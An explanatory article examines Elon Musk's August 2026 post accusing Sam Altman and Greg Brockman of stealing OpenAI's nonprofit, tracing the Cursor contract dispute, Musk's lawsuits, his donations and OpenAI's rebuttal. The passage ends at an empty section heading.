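# Musk's August 2026 claim that Altman and Brockman "stole" OpenAI's nonprofit

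## What Musk wrote on 29 August 2026 and what prompted it

On 29 August 2026 Elon Musk wrote on his social network, X, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the AI company OpenAI, "stole an open source nonprofit". Musk had sued over the same accusation in 2024, and earlier in 2026 a federal jury had found that he brought the case too late. A commercial quarrel prompted him to repeat the accusation. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it would stop supplying its AI models to Cursor, a programming tool that Musk's company SpaceX had just bought.

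Musk, the head of SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and helped fund its early work. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman, its president, were also co-founders, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI CEO Sam Altman of trying to ‘steal’* (2026) noted when Musk testified against them in April. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and sells other companies access to the models behind it. SpaceX began as a rocket company, but since February 2026 it has also included X (formerly Twitter) and xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's. Cursor, made by the start-up Anysphere, is an editor in which programmers write code with the help of AI models.

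### How SpaceX came to own Cursor

Much of the AI in Cursor comes from outside companies. Besides OpenAI's models, programmers can use Claude, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and models from Google and Musk's own Grok, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *马斯克飙脏话，痛斥OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼* (2026). SpaceX therefore bought a product that offers its competitors' models. It wanted Cursor's customers. SpaceX had gained large data centres when it absorbed xAI, but no coding tool that professional programmers already paid for, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cancels Cursor Partnership Citing Distrust of Elon Musk* explains.

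In April 2026, SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership that combined Cursor's product with SpaceX's computing power. The agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* (2026). SpaceX exercised the option in June, soon after going public, and agreed to pay the full $60 billion in stock. Some reports therefore date the acquisition to June, but the deal closed in August.

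Accounts date the closing to either 14 or 15 August. 凤凰网 gives the 14th, which fits the calendar better because of OpenAI's contract with Cursor.

### OpenAI's notice of 28 August

OpenAI announced its decision on Friday 28 August in an unsigned, four-paragraph statement on its website, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. OpenAI had told SpaceX that day that it intended to "wind down" the contract, with 12 November as the "proposed shutoff date". Both phrases leave some room for a settlement. Programmers could keep using the OpenAI models already in Cursor until the shutoff.

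OpenAI could cancel under a change-of-control clause, a contract term that lets one side end the deal when the other side gets a new owner. OpenAI wrote that its agreement with Cursor gave it only "a limited time window" to cancel after such a change. On that description, OpenAI did not have to show that SpaceX had misused anything, but it would have lost this right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. This explains why it acted two weeks into the new ownership, before SpaceX had built up any record as Cursor's owner.

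OpenAI did not state the length of the window, but said it had set the cancellation for the latest date it could. That date, 12 November, is ninety days after 14 August, and ninety days is a common period in commercial contracts. A closing on 15 August would make it eighty-nine. The clause is not public, so this is an inference from the dates, but together with the Chinese report it makes 14 August the more likely closing date.

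Effective immediately, Cursor would get no new OpenAI models before the shutoff. In its notice, OpenAI named Astra, the model it was about to release, and referred to "a new level of accountability" for how customers use it. OpenAI linked the model's name to its own page about critical cyber capabilities, so hacking was probably among the misuses it had in mind. Free Press Journal reported that Cursor would not get Astra "under any circumstance". That is firmer than OpenAI's wording, which covers the period before the shutoff and leaves open what a new agreement might allow.

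The loss of Astra may have affected programmers used to working with OpenAI's models in Cursor before the November date, because a coding tool becomes less competitive as soon as a supplier releases a new model that it can't offer.

OpenAI's stated reason was that "we cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms". It cited two earlier episodes, one at Twitter after Musk bought it and one at xAI, in which it said Musk's companies had broken their agreements with OpenAI. It added that with a partner as large as SpaceX, it normally relies on a specially written contract to secure both compliance and safety. The implication was that such a contract would be of little use if SpaceX did not keep it.

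OpenAI did not mention its rivalry with xAI. That rivalry may have played a part, since OpenAI would otherwise have kept supplying a direct competitor's subsidiary, but the notice offers no evidence either way. Musk, not OpenAI, brought up the company's origins as a nonprofit.

### The post

Musk replied within hours. *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, places his reply "early on Saturday". The exact time can be computed from the post's identification number, which appears in Free Press Journal's link to the post and in The News International's *OpenAI-Cursor clash widens as Altman-Musk feud heats up* (2026). Musk posted at 05:32 Universal Time on 29 August. That was 1:32 a.m. on the American east coast and still Friday evening in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

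The short post opens with "I couldn't care less", referring to the loss of OpenAI's models. It then calls "Scam Altman and Greg Stockman" two "utterly untrustworthy" people, using a vulgar noun that PYMNTS replaced with "[expletives]", and ends with the charge that they "stole an open source nonprofit". Reuters quoted the same phrases without the nicknames. A complete Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *马斯克回应OpenAI断供Cursor* (2026) agrees with the English at each point, prints both nicknames in Latin letters, and translates the censored noun with a word that means roughly "bastards". The press reports of that weekend all quote this post and no other by Musk on the subject.

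Musk misspelt the names deliberately. "Scam" implies that Altman is a swindler. Musk had used both names in April, on the day the trial opened, according to Business Today (2026), and he explained "Stockman" in the post that Deccan Herald reproduced: "Greg got tens of billions of stock for himself". The August post does not otherwise spell out this claim about personal gain, so reports that left out the nicknames also left out the claim.

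One Russian report changed the accusation. *Маск оскорбил руководство OpenAI и обвинил его в краже технологий* (Карпенко, 2026), published on the Russian news site Vesti, has Musk say that the two men stole "source codes" from a nonprofit organisation, and its headline refers to a theft of technology. Musk did not allege this in the post. In the English, "open source" describes the nonprofit, but the translator probably took "source" for the thing stolen and the nonprofit for its victim. The difference is large because the theft of source code would be a matter of trade secrets, with some other organisation as the injured party, and it would be odd to accuse someone of stealing code that anyone was free to copy. RT на русском's *Маск обозвал глав OpenAI «ненадёжными засранцами» и обвинил в краже* (2026) correctly reported an alleged theft of the nonprofit itself.

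Some English-language outlets softened Musk's sentence or added to it. Free Press Journal reported that he accused the two of having "taken over" what was once a nonprofit venture. The News International added that the theft happened when OpenAI "restructured away from its charitable roots". Musk may well have meant that, but his post did not say when or how the theft happened.

### The first responses

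Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and by then an executive at SpaceX, took a different tone from his new employer. On 28 August he wrote that Cursor was talking with OpenAI to resolve the matter. According to 凤凰网's account of his statement, he said that OpenAI's models made up about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's earliest customers and had always regarded its platform as "neutral infrastructure". The last phrase is a mild reproach, because a supplier of infrastructure does not normally ask who owns its customers.

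The 5% figure comes from the company with the most reason to play down the loss, and it measures share of traffic rather than of users or revenue. Programmers who send only their hardest problems to an OpenAI model would barely affect it, though they might miss the model badly. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, most work in Cursor did not depend on OpenAI, and Musk's indifference to losing its models was at least plausible as a business judgement. Truell said he did not expect most users to notice much, but he was still negotiating to keep the models.

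Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that the company planned to add computing power to support Claude in Cursor, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Anthropic competes with both OpenAI and SpaceX, so it had the same reason as OpenAI to be wary of supplying a rival's subsidiary, yet it chose to supply more. An AI company in a similar position could therefore judge the risk differently, but Anthropic also had a continuing partnership with SpaceX to protect and a competitor's customers to win, so its choice does not show that OpenAI's distrust was unfounded.

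Neither Altman nor Brockman appears to have answered the post. Reuters quoted no reply from either man on 29 August, and Free Press Journal, which updated its story on the 31st, reported none. Altman had responded to Musk in July, when Musk spent a day calling him a scammer on X. Altman mocked SpaceX's plans for data centres in orbit, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk's final reply included the phrase "stealing an open source AI charity". Altman had already addressed that accusation under oath at the trial in May, where he said it was difficult "to even wrap my head around that framing", as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. His silence in August is therefore poor evidence of anything, including a concession.

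### What the post asserts

Apart from the nicknames and the insult, Musk made four claims: that Altman and Brockman took something, that it was a nonprofit, that it was open source, and that the two men are untrustworthy. These need separate treatment because each could be true or false regardless of the others, and the relevant evidence differs.

"Nonprofit" here means a charity, an organisation that has no owners and whose assets must serve a stated public purpose. It may charge for its services, pay good salaries and even own a profitable company, but it may not distribute its surplus to private persons as if they were shareholders. Because a charity has no owner to steal from, "stole" makes sense only if it means that the people who ran the charity used its property, or the control of it, for private advantage. Reuters summarised Musk's lawsuit in the same way, as a claim that the defendants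 had betrayed the original mission "for their own enrichment".

Whether anything of the sort happened depends on what became of OpenAI's legal form, which has changed twice:

- In 2015 OpenAI began as a nonprofit.
- In 2019 it created a capped-profit company, a for-profit arm in which investors could earn returns only up to a limit and over which the nonprofit had control.
- In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests, and gave the nonprofit a fixed shareholding in it.

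The nonprofit still exists, under the name OpenAI Foundation, and a defender of OpenAI can fairly point to this. But its survival doesn't settle the accusation, because a charity can continue to exist legally after giving up valuable property or control on poor terms. The useful questions are what the nonprofit transferred, who received it, and what the nonprofit got in return.

It is unclear which of the two changes Musk meant. His first lawsuit, in early 2024, came before the second change, and Fortune (2024) described the suit's target as OpenAI's close relationship with Microsoft, its largest partner. By August 2026 he could have meant the company of 2019, the partnership with Microsoft, the recapitalisation of 2025, or the whole course of events. In the lawsuit Musk accused OpenAI and Microsoft along with Altman and Brockman, but on X he named only the two men. A change in corporate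 structure normally needs the consent of a board and sometimes of public officials, so the claim that these two in particular "stole" the nonprofit requires more proof than the claim that the nonprofit lost out.

"Open source" is a separate matter from the nonprofit, though Musk combines them in one phrase. In software, where the term originated, a program is open source when its developers publish it so that anyone may use, study and change it. The meaning is less settled for AI models, because a company can publish or withhold a model's two main parts, the code and the weights, independently. The code is the instructions for training and running the model. The weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces and in which the model's abilities reside. If a company releases only the code, outsiders must train a comparable model themselves, which may cost more than they can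 afford.

Strictly speaking, only works can be open source, so Musk's phrase must mean a nonprofit that published its work or had promised to. He made the stronger claim, that there was a promise, in the 2024 lawsuit, where Fortune reported that he alleged a founding agreement under which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public's benefit and would open its code to the public. OpenAI disputed his account of its founding commitments. A nonprofit does not have to publish its work. Plenty of charities keep their research private, and for-profit companies often publish code. Whether OpenAI stopped publishing its models, or broke a promise to publish, is therefore a separate question from whether anyone took the charity's assets without paying a fair price.

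The charge of untrustworthiness, unlike the others, is a judgement of character, and one can test it only indirectly, by comparing what Altman and Brockman committed to do with what they did. It is also the only part of the post that addresses the issue in OpenAI's notice, which said that Musk's companies do not keep their contracts. Musk replied that the people making the complaint were themselves unreliable, and gave the nonprofit as his example. He did not deny OpenAI's claim or defend the conduct of Twitter or xAI.

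## Musk's case that a charity was taken

A Reuters report in Malaysia's The Star described Musk as "repeating his assertion" in the August post. He had made the accusation in earlier posts, in two lawsuits and, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), during more than seven hours on the witness stand. His reasoning is more careful than the word "stole" suggests, but over the years he and his lawyers changed the wording of the accusation, the date of the alleged wrong and whom they blamed for it.

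### From a question to an accusation

Musk's first public complaints were about secrecy and Microsoft, and he did not accuse anyone of theft. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in his later lawsuit, quoted both remarks in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

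He returned to the subject in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'* (Prakash, 2023) reproduces two of his posts. In February he wrote that OpenAI had been created as an open-source nonprofit to serve as a counterweight to Google, and was now a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". In March he said he was confused about how a nonprofit to which he had given about $100 million "somehow became" a for-profit worth $30 billion, and asked, "If this is legal, why doesn't everyone do it?" These posts contain most of his later case, but in them he did not identify a culprit or mention Altman or Brockman.

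Musk named Altman and Brockman as defendants when he sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. In the state *Complaint* (2024), his lawyers claimed breach of an alleged "Founding Agreement". By their account, OpenAI had to remain an open-source nonprofit, develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, and keep its work secret only for safety reasons.

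The lawyers dated the breach to 2023. That year, OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4 secret. In November the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. The lawyers objected much less to earlier events. They accepted that OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019 to serve the nonprofit's mission, at least initially, and they stressed that Microsoft's 2020 licence did not cover AGI. Part of their case therefore depended on the claim that GPT-4 was already AGI.

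Musk withdrew this suit in June 2024 without explanation, a day before a judge was due to rule on whether to dismiss it (Fortune, 2024). He filed the second suit in federal court on 5 August, with different lawyers and a different account of what had happened. The federal *Complaint* (2024) opens with "altruism versus greed" and describes OpenAI's charitable aims as bait in Altman's "long con", so the alleged wrong now began with the founding. His lawyers also added the allegation that property had left the nonprofit, saying Altman had "systematically drained" it of technology and personnel. They described Brockman as Altman's "long-time associate" and said he had helped to manipulate Musk.

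The word "charity" became prominent that autumn. Throughout the opening pages of the August complaint, Musk's lawyers had called OpenAI a "non-profit". They filed a *First Amended Complaint* (2024) on 14 November, and most of its text survives in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), in which they noted that they had changed little else. The *Second Amended Complaint* calls OpenAI a "tax-exempt charity" and accuses the defendants, who by then included Microsoft, of "looting" it. The lawyers had also added a claim for breach of charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated property only for the charitable purpose for which it was given. The word "charity" suited that claim, and probably also suited a jury, because it brings to mind people who have lost something more readily than "nonprofit", which sounds like a tax category.

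Outside court in those months, Musk spoke more about Altman's character than about property. *Elon Musk is ratcheting up his attacks on his old partner* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in October 2024, "I don't trust OpenAI. I don't trust Sam Altman." He worried that an untrustworthy man might control the most powerful AI. In February 2025, after Altman publicly turned down a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI by Musk and other investors, Musk called him a "swindler" (Rumage, *From Bromance to Bitter Feud*). In November 2025, shortly after the recapitalisation, he summed up his case in a post to Altman on X: "You stole a non-profit."

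Brockman also used the word "steal" in his private notes from November 2017, which Gonzalez Rogers quoted in her order. He wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk, by converting it into a for-profit company without him. The note helped Musk's side, although Brockman was writing about stealing from Musk, and Musk says that Altman and Brockman stole from the public.

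On 27 April 2026, as the trial began, Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity. Full stop." Business Today's *Scam Altman, Greg Stockman* (2026) printed the post, in which he said both men gained privately, Brockman through his stock and Altman through a share of "dozens of OpenAI side deals." He predicted that Altman would also receive tens of billions in stock once the lawsuit was over. He did not mention open source in the post.

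Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury the next day that "the defendants in this case stole a charity" (Michigan Public, 2026). Two days later William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk why he had not started a nonprofit since leaving OpenAI. Musk answered that he had believed OpenAI was that nonprofit, "but they stole it", and called this "the entire basis of this lawsuit" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

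Musk kept using the same language after he lost in May. On 10 July Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had taken company secrets to help OpenAI build hardware. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Musk seized on the news, and he and Altman then traded insults. In his last reply, which included the line about the stolen "open source AI charity", Musk also joked about Altman's parole officer and claimed that Altman had gone on to steal "all of Apple's phone technology" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*).

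The two accusations have little in common. Apple accuses a competitor of taking secrets that Apple owned, while Musk's complaint concerns an organisation that has no owner. The parole joke also suggests a crime, but Musk's lawsuit was civil.

Seven weeks later, in the August post, he again named Brockman alongside Altman and wrote "nonprofit" instead of "charity". His basic complaint since 2023 has been that OpenAI was built as a nonprofit and is now run for profit. "Open source" was prominent in 2023 and made up half of the alleged Founding Agreement, but he left it out of his post at the start of the trial and returned to it in July. He no longer mentions Microsoft, his main target in 2023, in the short versions of the complaint.

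### How much Musk gave

Musk's figure for his donations has fallen each time he or his lawyers have stated it, from about $100 million in 2023 to more than $44 million in 2024 and $38 million at the trial.

The last figure, $38 million, has the best support. Gonzalez Rogers included it among the undisputed facts, and Musk confirmed it under oath. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). About $12.7 million of this paid the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. The remaining $25 million or so equals five of the $5 million quarterly payments Musk made in 2016 and 2017. He was still paying rent three years after June 2017, so the press accounts that date the full $38 million to before that month can be right only about the quarterly gifts.

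The $44 million comes from the state *Complaint*, in which Musk's lawyers gave yearly sums of over $15 million for 2016, nearly $20 million for 2017, about $3.5 million for each of the next two years, and a remainder for 2020. Fortune (2024) put the total at $44.6 million in October of that year, so the higher figure was still in use after the first lawsuit ended. For the years after Musk left the board in February 2018, the complaint and the judge's order nearly agree, at a little under $10 million. Almost all of the $6 million difference must therefore come from 2016 and 2017. The lawyers may have counted payments in those years that the financial records did not support, but that is a guess.

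In his 2023 post, Musk said he had "donated" $100 million. Under cross-examination, he said his contributions came to more than $100 million when he counted his reputation and other things of value along with the money, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). That total depends on his own valuation of his help, and readers of the 2023 post would not have understood the figure that way. Savitt contrasted the cash Musk gave with OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement, which said Musk had committed to give as much as $1 billion over time. Musk answered that he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017.

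The shrinking total hurts Musk's credibility more than his argument. If a charity must use its property for its stated purpose, that duty is the same whether a donor gave $38 million or $100 million. The amount matters more to his claim that OpenAI "would not exist" without him, but he bases that claim at least as much on what he did besides donating.

### The argument step by step

Without the insults, the case that Musk and his lawyers made runs as follows:

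1. Musk gave OpenAI money, and lent it his name, for a public purpose.
2. The nonprofit used them to build up a staff, technology and a good reputation, and its leaders kept these.
3. The leaders moved the value into a company from which they and outside investors could profit.
4. They therefore took something that belonged to the public.

Nobody disputes that Musk gave a great deal. Besides the money, his lawyers cite his recruiting at a time when Google was making lavish counter-offers to the researchers OpenAI wanted. They say a phone call from him persuaded Ilya Sutskever to leave Google and become OpenAI's chief scientist. In his April post, Musk added that he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company and chose not to.

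The dispute is over the terms of Musk's donations. Gonzalez Rogers said Musk claims he attached "two fundamental terms" to them: that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Savitt told the jury there was no record of a promise to stay a nonprofit forever or to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

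OpenAI also disputed that Musk was the donor. In a motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that he "did not make the cash donations" on which his claim rested. Much of the money had passed through intermediaries. One was YC.org, which collected gifts for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption. The others were donor-advised funds, accounts in which a sponsoring charity takes ownership of a gift and the donor only recommends where it should go. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument and observed that neither side had identified a case in which an intermediary failed to pass on Musk's money when asked.

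The most original part of Musk's argument concerns what the leaders kept. He objected to starting as a charity and then switching to for-profit, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". He does not object to profit in general, and he conceded on the stand that his other companies, including xAI, are for-profit.

Musk testified that a nonprofit enjoys "the moral high ground" and "a halo effect". It can attract gifts, tax advantages and idealistic staff that an ordinary start-up would have to pay for or do without. In his view, if the founders wanted to get rich, they should have started their own company without his donations. He told the jury that he had been "a fool" who provided free funding for a start-up, repeating the words of an email he sent his co-founders in September 2017, when he threatened to stop funding them.

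Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* lists as the things taken the intellectual property, employees and relationships that OpenAI had developed with the help of Musk's name and contributions, its tax status and public goodwill. It also claims that the for-profit affiliates had no other source of value. This is a stronger claim than the argument requires, and it leaves out the billions that Microsoft later invested.

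The transfer of the nonprofit's assets and staff is the best documented part of the case. After OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and every employee to the for-profit side, according to the undisputed part of Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The parties disagree about how gradual the change was, whether OpenAI told Musk enough about it, and whether the nonprofit received a fair return.

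Musk's testimony made this part of his case a question of degree. He said he would have accepted a for-profit arm that served the nonprofit and limited investors' returns, but complained that "the for-profit has become the main thing". When Savitt asked him the next day about accepting a cap on investors' profits, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is." With a "super high" one, he said, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point". His lawyers had also conceded that some of the alleged broken promises were "matters of degree", while insisting that OpenAI was by now far over the line. This position is reasonable, but it makes "stole" harder to defend, because a theft normally happens at a particular moment, while Musk's account depends on OpenAI crossing a threshold that he did not specify.

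Musk's conclusion that the property belonged to the public became clearer as the case went on. In the federal *Complaint*, his lawyers wrote that he had been "conned along with the public". At that stage he wanted compensation for himself, which Fortune reported in October 2024 as three times his donations. By the trial he was asking for up to $134 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The later demand fits his argument much better, because if the assets belonged to the public, the remedy is to return them to the charity.

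OpenAI denies that the charity lost anything. It described its Foundation as "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever" after the judge sent the case to trial.

In the state complaint, Musk's lawyers compared OpenAI to a charity that takes donations to protect the Amazon rainforest, then creates a logging company that uses the fruits of those donations to clear the trees. The comparison works only if OpenAI's business defeats the nonprofit's purpose, as logging defeats conservation. OpenAI disputes that, saying the company pays for the original mission.

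### Three phases of trust

Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent for more than a year after it announced its for-profit arm, and he did not sue until 2024. He explained both facts by describing three phases in his relationship with OpenAI. At first he was "enthusiastically supportive", then he became "a little uncertain" about whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission, and finally he concluded that "they were looting the nonprofit".

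Microsoft's licence belongs to the middle phase. Musk testified that Altman reassured him in a text that the technology would stay open and available to all. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* that Musk dated the final phase to late 2022, when he said he feared that Altman was trying to "steal the charity". News of a further $10 billion investment by Microsoft prompted this fear. He took the size of the investment to mean that Microsoft expected a large return, and he worried that the company might come to control AGI. He recalled texting Altman, "What the hell is going on?" At about that time, Altman offered him a stake in the company, which he refused because "it felt like a bribe".

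The dates mattered because the statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue after discovering the alleged wrong. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, which was within the limit if he made the discovery in late 2022 but too late if he made it in 2019 or 2020. Savitt asked why he had not sued after leaving the board in 2018. "I would have sued sooner if I thought the charity had been stolen sooner," Musk said.

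OpenAI disputed this chronology more than any other part of Musk's testimony. Savitt produced old emails and texts to suggest that Musk knew enough to sue as early as 2019, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. After the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. Musk's 2020 remark that Microsoft had captured OpenAI also seems to express more than slight doubt.

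Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was, or that nearly all of the nonprofit's assets had moved to the for-profit arm. A donor could know that the arm existed without knowing that it held almost everything. The jury nevertheless found that Musk had sued too late.

### The warning about charitable giving

Musk has always argued that the case matters beyond OpenAI. In March 2023 he asked why everyone doesn't do what OpenAI had done if it is legal. His lawyers expanded on that warning a year later in the state complaint. If OpenAI's conduct were lawful, they argued, clever investors would found nonprofits instead of companies, pay for the research with tax-deductible gifts, and move the technology into a for-profit company once it worked.

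The lawyers calculated that a donor who gives a dollar to a nonprofit recovers about 50 cents through lower state and federal income tax, while an ordinary investor who puts a dollar into a start-up gets no such relief. If both end up with the same share of the profits, the donor has paid half as much, and taxpayers have covered the difference. The lawyers compared this advantage to a basketball game in which one team's baskets count double, and argued that honest start-ups would have to copy the method or lose.

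The arithmetic is correct under the lawyers' assumptions, but it describes a donor who later shares in the profits. Musk took no stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm. Others received the shares, so his experience is better evidence of a different danger, that donors will stop giving if the people who run a charity can later turn its work into private wealth.

By 2026 this had become his main point. In his April post he asked whether Americans wanted a legal precedent that "it is ok to loot a charity", and predicted that this would undermine charitable giving in the United States "forever". He told the jury much the same the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Testifies He's Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman's 'Looting'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had wronged the charity, so the verdict set no such precedent.

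## OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that anyone took its nonprofit. It has argued its case on its website since Musk first sued in 2024, and in joint court filings with Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), posted on 16 January, summarizes the argument. According to the post, Musk agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and he left after his co-founders refused to let him control it. The post also says that the nonprofit still controls the business and is far richer than donations could have made it, and that Musk attacks OpenAI because he now owns a competitor.

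### What Musk accepted in 2017

OpenAI wrote the January post in reply to a court filing in which Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman's private notes. The post reprinted the quotations with more of the surrounding text. For example, the lawyers had quoted Musk as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the longer passage, he asks how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a company with shareholders.

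Musk is on record as having considered a for-profit company. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published the registration of a public benefit corporation that his wealth manager set up in September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new form. Musk therefore cannot argue that having any for-profit arm would have betrayed the charity, and he did not argue this at the trial. He objected only to "the tail wagging the dog", according to PC Gamer's *'Motivated by jealousy...' OpenAI lashes out at Elon in blog post*.

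OpenAI goes further and says Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", which is a generous interpretation. He agreed to the idea of a company alongside a nonprofit, but the talks collapsed before the founders settled how to divide profits and control, and that division is what he now complains about.

The two sides also explain Musk's departure differently. OpenAI's lawyer Savitt told the jury that "since he couldn't control OpenAI, he left it", SiliconANGLE reported. Musk testified that he left because Altman and Brockman proposed a for-profit with equal shares for each co-founder, which he thought "unfair and inappropriate". Both accounts describe a dispute over ownership. Musk did ask for initial control in an email, but he wrote in it that this would "change quickly".

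OpenAI's version leaves out some of what happened between the failed talks and Musk's resignation. The talks failed in September 2017, but Musk stayed on the board until February 2018 and urged that Tesla absorb OpenAI. In its January post, OpenAI acknowledged that in November his co-founders had privately considered removing him, and Brockman's notes from that month include the words "we want him out". They took no action, and Musk resigned. The dispute over control is a plausible reason, but he also said at the time that he did not believe OpenAI could raise enough money.

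### Why OpenAI says it needed investors

OpenAI's argument about money rests on a premise about its mission, not on Musk's character. Its charter says that to influence how AGI turns out, OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". A charity that only studied other organisations' models would need far less money. Musk accepted the premise, since he wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google.

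The next step in OpenAI's argument is the cost of staying at the front. In 2017 OpenAI trained software to play the video game Dota 2, and found that a general learning method kept improving with more computing power. That July, OpenAI's researchers told Musk they wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. They estimated that this would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it over the next year. A rich donor could cover those sums, but the researchers also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year. They believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. That November the co-founders told Musk they would eventually need to raise $10 billion, according to *The truth Elon left out*, and he said this seemed impossible.

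Demand for computing power did grow at roughly that pace. OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims against Musk that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 67 times as much as GPT-3. The cost rose more slowly because chips improved, but it still far exceeded the 2017 budget.

Donors had given much less. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That is roughly $135 million in total, a little over 1% of the $10 billion. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk wrote that December that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year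 immediately".

Few individuals can afford to give away a billion dollars. Companies and investment funds have far more to spend, but they manage it for shareholders or clients, so they need the prospect of a large return before they risk it on research that may fail. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it can't offer them a stake in future profits.

The capped-profit company of 2019 solved this problem because it could sell a share of its future profits, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. It could also offer a share to researchers, whom competitors were paying partly in stock. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, about seven times the total donors had given. Microsoft has since argued in court filings that its investments were "necessary for OpenAI to pursue its mission", according to SiliconANGLE.

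By 2024 OpenAI was making a similar argument against the cap, saying that its competitors could offer ordinary shares, which investors and employees understood better. It said investors in its most recent funding rounds had insisted on terms that let them withhold money, or reclaim it with interest, unless OpenAI simplified its structure. In December 2024 it announced a plan for a public benefit corporation with "ordinary shares of stock" (quoted in Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*). The terms are good evidence of what investors wanted, but OpenAI had agreed to them, so it had partly created the pressure it was describing.

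The claim that donors could not have given enough is a judgement, although the sums they gave are facts. Donations fell short partly because of the quarrel. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complains that he had supplied 70% of the cash. He had already threatened to stop giving unless his co-founders committed to staying. In January 2018 he still named a "major increase in funds donated" as one way to expand OpenAI.

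Even so, the full $1 billion Musk once promised to guarantee would have covered only a tenth of the $10 billion. OpenAI has a strong case that it needed investors of some kind. Its case for the particular terms is weaker, because needing capital does not determine how high to set the cap or how much of the business the nonprofit should keep.

### A richer nonprofit

When Musk wrote "You stole a non-profit" in November 2025, Altman replied on X that he had helped turn something Musk had left for dead into what should become the largest nonprofit ever. He said this required a structure like OpenAI's current one, and reminded Musk that he had wanted Tesla to take over OpenAI, which would have left no nonprofit.

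Two months later, in *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what the nonprofit had raised in donations. According to PC Gamer, the Foundation has also announced an initial $25 billion commitment to work that includes curing diseases and reducing the risks of AI. OpenAI also says that it spent the $38 million Musk donated exactly as he intended, and that he took a tax deduction for it.

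Nobody disputes that the nonprofit exists and is rich on paper, though most of its wealth depends on the value of one company. Comparing the value of its shares with past donations does not fully answer Musk, who objects to what the nonprofit gave up, including its right to all profits above the investors' caps.

OpenAI defends itself partly by saying that the nonprofit "still controls" the business, but in December 2024 it planned to give up that control. Under that plan, the new public benefit corporation would have run and controlled OpenAI's business, while the nonprofit hired its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would remain in control. By then, Musk had spent more than five months asking a court to block the restructuring.

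### The charge that Musk is helping xAI

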